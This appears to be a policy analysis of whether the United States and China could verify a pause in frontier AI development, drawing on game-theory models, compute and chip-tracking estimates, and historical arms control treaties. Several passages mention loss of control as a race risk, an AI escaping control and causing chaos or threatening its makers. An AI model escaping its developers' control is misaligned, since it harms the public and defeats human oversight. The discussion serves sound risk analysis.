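Detection can make compliance worthwhile even with the payoffs in the first table. Suppose a violator that gets caught scores 1, because the other side then races too. If the chance of being caught is *q*, the expected score for cheating is 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, compared with 3 for complying. Cheating has no advantage once *q* reaches one third.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises with the prize for racing alone. If that prize were 10 instead of 4, cheating would be the better choice until the chance of being caught reached about 78%. The required chance also rises if the violator can keep part of its lead after being caught. With the original prize of 4 and a score of 2 for a caught violator, it is 50%. How much of the lead the violator keeps depends on how early the other side finds out.

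A one-third chance of being caught may deter a government that calculates carefully, but it gives the other side little protection if that government cheats anyway. It might do so because it misjudged the odds or valued the lead more than its rival supposed. Two times out of three, the cheating would go undetected and leave the complying side with a score of 0. Late discovery wouldn't help the complying side either, because sanctions might cut the violator's score to 1 but the complying side would still be behind.

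Suppose the chance of being caught is two thirds. Cheating against a complying rival is then worth 2, as in the stag hunt. If discovery always comes too late to help the victim, a country should still comply only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to comply. If discovery comes early enough for the victim to start racing and score 1, complying alone is worth two thirds on average, and a 25% likelihood is enough. The violator's penalty is the same in both cases, so the threshold falls only because the victim expects to lose less.

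Wagman aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that complying is the rational choice. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, models two rivals that repeatedly choose, until AGI arrives, whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but deterring a rival from cheating to reach AGI first requires detection. The threat of punishment also weakens as AGI seems to draw near, because less time remains to punish a cheat. Sytsma and Moon suggest agreeing early on rewards or penalties that would apply after AGI arrives.

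### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for a race undermines itself. They accept its two assumptions for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They then identify three dangers.

- **War.** A country that expects to end up at its rival's mercy has a reason to attack the rival's data centres first. It might hold off if it hadn't noticed the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if it thought it could still win. But a rival that hasn't noticed the stakes isn't racing, a project this large is hard to hide, and a close race leaves no time for safety.
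- **Loss of control.** To give one country an advantage over every other army, AI would have to improve extremely fast. That would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling it, and an uncontrolled system of such power would threaten its own makers.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people who controlled the system could dominate their own country as well. An American victory might therefore end American democracy.

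Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. Their payoff table fits their text only if the second player's score comes first in each cell. On that reading, a country scores 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for complying alone. With these numbers, complying is the better choice if the probability that the other side complies is above one ninth. This is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the 10 is illustrative, and a government that valued mutual restraint at 3 would need much more assurance that the other side would comply.

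The paper also includes an example in which a rational government races. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building one to 5% would reverse the decision, even though some risk of cheating would remain.

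In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This holds only if racing while the other holds back is worth less than mutual restraint, or if a state that cheats faces a large enough risk of punishment.

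### How a decisive advantage restores the dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when each game applies. In their model, one country gets AGI first and receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If either country speeds up by neglecting safety, both pay a cost *c* for the risk of catastrophe. A careful country facing a reckless one still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

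(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by speeding up while the other stays careful. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 2.4. This is less than a shared cost of 3, so the game is a stag hunt. If *A* rises to 20, the gain rises to 5.4, which exceeds the shared cost, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world gives *A* a very high value, so it might race despite a serious risk of catastrophe.

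Katzke and Futerman could reply that *c* rises with *A*, because a system able to defeat every army would do more damage if it escaped control. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent and list this among their model's limits. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes both effects. In Root's one-off game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. The prospect of AI-designed "wonder weapons" makes the rivalry worse, but adding risks such as misuse and loss of control can create conditions for cooperation.

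It is unclear whether AI could give any country a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the leading country would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept, which is technically very demanding. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites arguments that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and that espionage could make any lead short-lived. But governments act on what they believe, and Patell and Guest warn that the perceived threat alone could lead a rival to attack.

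They also explain why promises would do little to calm that fear. They discuss an American promise not to use powerful AI to destroy other states, but the same problems apply to a promise not to build it. A country about to gain overwhelming power may see forfeiting a sum of money that looks large today as trivial, and its leaders' goals may change once dominance is within reach.

### When one side is ahead

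The tables so far treat the two countries as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give one of them a lead. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe if a country that raced wins, a figure they base on expert surveys. They then ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be, compared with the benefit of a safe win, for each side to prefer pausing. In their model, pausing means taking the greatest care, so a country that pauses can still win.

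In a winner-takes-all race between evenly matched countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas imply that each should match the other's pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If coming first brought only 70% of the winner-takes-all advantage, the threshold would fall to 0.8. So fear of losing drives the race as much as indifference to danger does.

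Now suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries raced or both paused, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good. The leader then prefers to pause even if the follower races. The follower prefers to race even if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this case "subversion". If the United States were the leader and both governments saw the stakes this way, it would be complying alone. However, the model doesn't include inspections or penalties, and each country makes only one choice.

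An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because cooperation would preserve the balance of power. Roussel and colleagues find that both sides are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Both can be right, because a close race makes an agreement more valuable but also harder to keep.

### The American fear

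Bessent expressed the American version of this fear on 8 September, when he ruled out a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* quotes him as saying, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." A week later, a member of the House Financial Services Committee suggested that it didn't matter who developed superintelligence first. Bessent replied that it made a great difference whether good or bad people had it, according to *【ＡＩ】貝森特強調美國須保持對華AI技術領先* (2026), a report from Hong Kong's etnet.

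In terms of the tables, Bessent puts complying alone at 0 or worse. If China is certain to race, the United States should race in both games. His conclusion therefore rests on his prediction about China, and the evidence is mixed. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. On the day Bessent spoke, US agencies accused Alibaba and other Chinese companies of extracting huge amounts of output from American models, possibly with their government's knowledge. This suggests that Chinese companies are trying hard to catch up. But Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. And MacCarthy reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that Beijing is moving towards limiting its most capable models to approved users, though such a rule doesn't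 slow their development.

None of this shows what China would do if the United States paused too. Bessent ruled out a pause by the United States alone. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party has its own reason to want limits, because an AI that escaped control and caused nationwide chaos could threaten the party's rule. The think tank infers this from the party's interest in staying in power and doesn't cite a Chinese decision to slow down.

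Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, doubts that an agreement would help. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, he argues that Beijing is unlikely to accept serious limits on its AI and unlikely to keep them if it does. His best evidence is the 2024 AI dialogue. He writes that the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls. He adds that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that China has never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

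The 2024 meeting is evidence about what Beijing wanted to negotiate, but it set no limit that Beijing could break. McGuire also calls China's record on arms control commitments poor, though his essay names no violation. He is more persuasive on China's incentives. He put China eight months behind the United States, close enough for Beijing to believe it could catch up, and a cap might freeze that gap.

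McGuire's remedy is "maximum pressure". He argues that tighter export controls would widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months, and that China would then accept limits because it feared American AI and keep them because it feared being caught. In Roussel and colleagues' model, however, the wider the gap, the worse a catastrophe has to look before the follower will match the leader's pause, because the follower has less to lose by gambling. Their model leaves out the detection and reprisals that McGuire relies on. His plan therefore depends on American intelligence being good enough to catch a violation, yet he also writes that any agreement would be impossible to verify.

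### The Chinese fear

Chinese commentators describe the United States as the side that won't hold back. An article in China-US Focus, a website based in Hong Kong, uses the prisoner's dilemma to argue that American policy has moved from "hitting the brakes" to "stepping on the gas". Its evidence includes Trump's decision to rescind Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Chinese think tank Center for China and Globalization, said that China would never allow any country to achieve AI dominance, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Gao doesn't speak for the government, but he expressed the same fear about the United States that Bessent expressed about China.

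The clearest demands came in a post by the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), shortly before the September talks. Observers widely read the post as a signal of Beijing's conditions. CCTV said that the two sides should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and that the United States should prove any rules are "equally effective against its own companies" before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks. It asked Washington to investigate companies such as Anthropic, publish how they identify dangers, and subject them to outside audits.

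The first condition reflects a suspicion that Americans would use safety rules to keep China behind. McGuire's essay recommends pairing safety talks with a campaign to widen the American lead, which gives Beijing some grounds for that suspicion. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Neither McGuire nor Amodei was setting government policy, but a Chinese official who read them could reasonably ask whether a cap would make both countries safer or simply preserve the American lead.

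The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has mostly met CCTV's second condition. Washington restricted two Anthropic models in June, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The government's voluntary testing programme exempts Chinese models that anyone can download, so American companies face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do. State attorneys general are also investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

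Washington's controls on finished models are evidence against the charge that it leaves its own companies alone, but they don't show that it would enforce a limit on training. Beijing also can't check what the testing standards require, because they are confidential. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models, but only from January 2028.

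## How much of a head start could a violator gain before being caught?

Inspections can calm these fears only if they expose a violation while the other side still has time to act, which arms control specialists call timely detection. The complying side must find evidence of cheating, decide that it is good enough, and respond before the violator can turn its lead into a decisive advantage. If those steps take seven months, a pact is safe against a rival that needs ten months to gain that advantage, but not against one that needs five.

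Nuclear inspectors plan more frequent visits when a state could turn its material into bomb parts sooner. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium as enough for a possible bomb. Its 2022 glossary estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to make bomb parts if the material is already metal, 1 to 3 months if it is still in spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months if the state starts with low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the rest of the bomb. Governments have no agreed figures of this kind for AI.

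### A model of the time to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pact between a leader and a follower whose AI is six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their frontier AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either side could attempt a breakout, which means exceeding the agreed limits to gain a lead. Gan asks how long the other side would have to respond, and whether the burden of enough monitoring to deter a breakout would outweigh the pact's benefits.

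The follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader. Let *G* be the gap in capability, *a* the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month. If the leader stands still and *a* and *δ* stay constant, the follower catches up after

(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy and has to cover the last stretch mostly on its own. In Gan's main example, it therefore takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. Both figures come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, in which a group of forecasters put the American lead at four to eight months and guessed that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Gan's model fits these figures only if the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, a share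 nobody has measured directly.

In Gan's model, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores 2.5 if both comply by pausing and 1 if both advance. If one advances in secret and the other doesn't respond in time, the first scores 3.2 and the second 0.6. Gan values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, which the countries share equally unless one succeeds in advancing alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's score and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country has a 90% chance of receiving 3 (1 for survival and 2 for its half of the control), so its score is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5.

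Before the pause begins, the two agree on a level of monitoring and each pays for it. If one of them cheats, inspectors find out at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. If a finding comes within the response window of *w* months, the other country resumes development and both score 1. The chance that inspectors find nothing in that time is e^(−*mw*), so cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

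This holds when the chance of detection is at least 32%, which means *mw* is at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, inspectors could meet that threshold even if they took 31 months on average to find a violation. But at that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

Much better protection would cost too much in this example. Each country gains 1.5 from the pact compared with a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 for each finding per month, so neither will pay for more than about 0.056 findings per month. Even at that rate, a violator with a 12-month window would escape detection about half the time. Dividing 0.383 by the unrounded rate gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If a country has less time than this to respond, deterring its rival costs more than the pact is worth.

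### Why the time runs out

During the pause, the gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. The later the trailing country starts cheating, the more compute it has and the faster it catches up. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Slowest average detection time that still deters, in months | Score for complying, after monitoring costs |
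|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

Racing scores 1, so by Gan's figures the pact stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. An inspection standard that works at the start can therefore become too slow. Inspectors who took ten months to find a violation would catch early cheating in time, but a follower that started cheating in month 12 would overtake the leader before they caught it.

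The date changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pact is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in an open race | 10.8 |
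| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

The result depends most on the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute. Gan chose the cost for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The growth rate is easier to check. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which matches the growth of OpenAI's own compute but is faster than two broader measures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. It also estimates that the world's total stock tripled in 2025, which means it doubled about every seven and a half months. A pact that also limited purchases of new chips would slow this growth and delay the date.

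Gan's main example may set the follower's own research speed too low, though. That speed is 13% of the leader's, which is what 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. If both countries used the same share of their compute for research, Gan's formula would put China's own research at about 37% of the American speed. Gan's results for values on either side of 37% put the last worthwhile month at 2.5 and 8.0.

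The pact also depends on each side believing that the other would resume racing. Gan's scores assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both race, but the figure is 80% in Gan's simulation of the AI Futures Project's scenario. A leader that believed this would rather fall behind than restart the race, so its threat to do so would not deter the other side. The threat would become credible after 6.1 months of safety research, when a race would be safe enough. The pact would then be worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

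### When the two countries are level

The closer the two countries are, the less time each has to respond. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The pact would not be worthwhile even at the start unless monitoring cost about half as much.

If their AI is equally capable, a secret advance puts the violator ahead at once. No amount of monitoring could deter that if any lead at all were decisive. Gan therefore assumes that the violator needs a lead of a certain size, measured in months of progress at full speed. If a 12-month lead is decisive and both countries have the same compute, a violator that starts *d* months into the pause needs

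12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12)) months

to gain it. That is 12 months at the start of the pause, 7 after a year and less than 4 after two years. The pact stops being worthwhile in month 12.4. If a nine-month lead is decisive, it lasts until month 5.7, and if six months is enough, it never starts. The evidence that would help most in planning a pact between equals is therefore evidence on how large a decisive lead has to be.

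### Slowing late or slowing throughout

Gan also compares ways for the leader to slow down alone while the follower races. If neither slows down, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 41% if the leader spreads the delay over the whole period by using only 5% of its compute to improve its models and 25% for safety research. A ceiling on monthly risk raises it to 97%, because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level with less safety research behind it.

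The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, arguing that the danger is greater then and that smarter AI can do more useful safety research. The two views are closer than they seem. The project would loosen the limit if China sped up, while Gan's ceiling is fixed. A pact that held back both countries would also remove Gan's objection, because the follower could no longer catch up while the leader waited.

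But a late pause would be harder to protect against cheating, because progress would be faster by then and a secret programme could get further before anyone found it. The AI Futures Project calls the compute that builds up unused under a long agreement "dry tinder", because it could allow very fast progress once the agreement ended. Gan's percentages also assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its development. If the other country carries on, spreading the delay leaves an 86% chance of catastrophe.

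### How fast a hidden cluster could break a limit

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a violator has 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a unit of compute. Each performs about 10^15 operations a second, and the violator gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform

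100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second,

or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. They would pass the limit after 25,000 seconds, which is about seven hours.

| H100 chips | Time to pass 10^24 FLOP | Total after 90 days | Time to reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 × 10^27 | 9 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 × 10^26 | 90 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 3 × 10^25 | 2.5 years |

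A cluster of 100,000 H100s was the largest single data centre in the world in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the record has since doubled every seven months.

A violator would have to go far beyond the limit to build anything new, so setting the limit this low gives the complying side some warning. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the limit. The 100,000 chips would need 145 days to do that much computation.

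Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days, then take two weeks to confirm what they found, and the other government takes two more weeks to respond. A run that began just after a visit could continue for 58 days and reach 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Weekly visits would cut this to 35 days and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Visiting even more often would save less than another week, because confirming the evidence and responding would still take four weeks. No schedule of visits could reliably stop the run at 10^24 FLOP. Stopping it that early would require instruments that monitor the chips continuously, or switching them off.

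The warning time also shrinks as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes the 100,000 chips 90 days to train now, then a year later it would take them 30 days at the low end of that range and a day and a half at the high end. At the high end, within 17 months a violator could train it without passing the limit. A pact that lasted for years would have to restrict research into better methods or keep lowering its limit.

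### Chips that already exist

Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the production line. Chips that companies and governments already own are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, including 1.12 million with Chinese owners. Researchers can't name the owners of hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions. The 100,000 chips in the calculation are only 0.5% of the world's stock.

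Estimates of China's total vary by much more than that. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. It later estimated that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by then (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Two estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, came to about 2.7 million and 2.8 million H100s. The difference between those two is as large as the whole hidden cluster, though ChinaTalk called them nearly identical.

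Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a violator could split a large training run between several smaller sites. If slow connections between the sites didn't reduce training speed much, eleven sites of 9,000 chips each could do nearly as much as the 100,000-chip cluster.

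The first inventory would therefore be especially important. If the parties tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only at the start of the pact, but any they missed could stay in use for years. A government that expected a pact could also stockpile chips beforehand, as Barnett points out.

### Could a lead of a few months be decisive?

The argument that a violator could gain a large head start depends on AI speeding up AI research. In Gan's model, the most capable AI makes research ten times as fast as it was at the start, with the same compute. A country developing at full speed takes about 15 months to get through the first half of the model's capability scale, but only three to get through the second. A three-month lead near the end could therefore cover half the scale.

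A violator might not need a large training run. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and argues that just running a model able to automate AI research could produce rapid progress. A country that already had such a model would have done most of the slow work, like a state with a stock of plutonium metal. But it would still need more than a handful of chips, because it would have to run many copies of the model as well as experiments.

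It is uncertain how close AI is to this point. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, including the top two on its capability index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. This is evidence against full automation of research, but models can speed up research without replacing an employee, and companies may have better models they haven't released. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would support slowing down only if automated research crossed set thresholds of risk.

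The opposing case is that a better model doesn't immediately make a country more powerful. Its armed forces must learn to use the model, and its factories must build whatever the model designs. New drones or missile defences would take time, and other countries could see much of the construction. In a paper on international security, OpenAI compares the present with the early Cold War, when adapting to new technologies took decades.

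A secret project might also lose its lead. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the argument behind Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed US-China agreement, is that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. In Gan's main example, a follower cheats from the first day, goes undetected for the full 36 months and overtakes the leader. But the leader then restarts with far more compute and still reaches the top of the capability scale first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first is decisive, the follower gains nothing lasting by cheating. Its breakout can succeed only if it can use its temporary lead before the leader recovers.

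Slow adoption gives the complying side less protection if the violator doesn't try to deploy its AI widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a violator could keep its AI within one organisation and use it for AI research, which would delay the wider effects. The lead could then grow for months without any new weapons or products to reveal it. Cyberattacks also need no factories, so a violator could use its lead to launch them almost at once, including against the data centres its rival would need to catch up. Slow adoption therefore protects best against conventional weapons, and a pact that relied on it would still need to detect secret AI research within months.

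## What happened when earlier agreements bound one side more than the other?

Rival powers have agreed to limit weapons before, and some of them cheated or withdrew. In five agreements made between 1922 and 2015, the other side often needed years to establish what had happened. It never suffered a decisive loss, because the new weapons arrived slowly or because it had other weapons to rely on.

How soon a state can detect cheating depends partly on how much inspection its rival accepts, and rivals have usually accepted very little.

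### Why states refuse inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states rarely limit their weapons partly because inspections can reveal military information unrelated to the agreement. Fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, they argue, because a state could always prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. States often refuse because a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, may also show how to attack the base. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of inspection is enough to deter cheating without giving the inspecting side a military advantage.

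In their model, one state may build a weapon in secret while the other watches. Let *λ* be the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the total benefit of the agreement to both sides, all of which can go towards rewarding compliance. *G* is what the violator would gain from the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying to build it. Leaving out the discount for future benefits, cheating doesn't pay if

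[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If the effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, a 22% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of success is 25%, the chance of detection has to be 87%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer inspection. So do weapons that resemble civilian equipment, because they are harder to spot. Closer inspection harms a state more if it keeps other secrets in the same buildings.

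In Coe and Vaynman's most striking example, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Many of the disputed sites were palaces where Saddam Hussein lived, or belonged to the office that protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. A state that turns inspectors away may therefore not be hiding anything the agreement bans.

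*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI can make an agreement easier to check, but that the information they provide can also give the side doing the checking a military advantage.

Coe and Vaynman developed their theory partly from the Washington Naval Treaty and the INF Treaty, so the other three agreements are a harder test of it.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

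After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at great expense. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%. American codebreakers were reading its delegation's telegrams and knew it would give way. In return for Japan's lower limit, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which left Japan the stronger power near its own shores.

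The treaty had no inspectors. Battleships were enormous, took years to build and stood in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could count them, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. American officials also worried that inspections would show Japan how weak the defences of the Philippines were. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, because trained conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to military use. Limits on either would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

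Spies could count ships but could not determine their tonnage. Japan and Italy both built cruisers well above the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. As Coe and Vaynman note, the Admiralty accepted that it might miss small excesses, because it expected to notice large ones.

Japan's more important move was to leave the treaty legally. Many of its naval officers resented the unequal ratio, and after other powers refused to grant Japan equality, it gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw. The treaty ended two years later. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. American intelligence underestimated its size and guns for most of the Second World War.

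Complying with the Washington Naval Treaty left the United States somewhat exposed, because Guam and the Philippines were still weakly fortified when Japan attacked them in 1941. But much of the American shortfall in ships was voluntary, since for years Congress had paid for fewer than the treaty permitted. In 1934 it voted to build up to the limits, and in 1938 and 1940 it voted to go far beyond them. A battleship took three or four years to build, so the two years' notice required for withdrawal gave useful warning. The unequal ratio lasted only until Japan stopped accepting a smaller share, and unequal limits on AI could fail in the same way.

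### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to make or keep germs and toxins as weapons. Members may still keep both for vaccines and other peaceful work. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

President Richard Nixon had already given up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, so it could accept a ban it had no way to verify.

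The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work went on at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States voiced its suspicions the next year, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and foreign scientists disagreed about which account was true. A defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed the scale of the programme in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed, 17 years after the convention took effect.

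The United States and its allies lost little because the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in war, but they were in more danger than they knew. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, described a Soviet stock of smallpox made for missiles. American doctors had stopped vaccinating the public against it in 1972.

Alibek also wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme. In December 1991 he toured their former weapons sites and found no sign of one. Without inspections to correct that belief, he at least had seen cheating as self-defence.

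Both sides signed the convention even though neither could check the other from a distance. This is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's theory, which is about agreements that actually stop states from arming, because the convention didn't stop the Soviet Union. When governments later tried to add inspections, they met the problem the theory describes. The same fermentation tank can produce a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector has to look closely at what a company is making to tell which it is. Russia kept British and American visitors out of its military laboratories in the 1990s. American drug companies feared for their trade secrets, especially after Russian inspectors had visited plants owned by Pfizer. In 2001 Washington rejected a plan for international inspections, arguing that they would miss cheats while exposing confidential research.

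### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846.

These missiles moved around on trucks, often at night, so satellites couldn't count them reliably. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused. American officials then realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that worked on stealth technology and radar. The two sides eventually settled for much less. Each could permanently monitor one of the other's missile plants, using a sensor that recognised a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Thirty foreign monitors lived near each plant and checked its fence and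 gates, but never went inside (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

The INF Treaty provided for inspections only until 2001. Russia later developed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and first tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then also fired it from a mobile launcher, at shorter range, and only then could American analysts connect the two sets of tests.

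By Baker's account, the United States accused Russia of a violation about five years after Russia began developing the missiles. It made the accusation public in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019, about a decade after development began. Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet total before the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was good enough, because it detected the violation before Russia had gained a substantial advantage. That conclusion depends on Russia having built the missiles slowly, whereas a secret AI programme could train several generations of models in five years.

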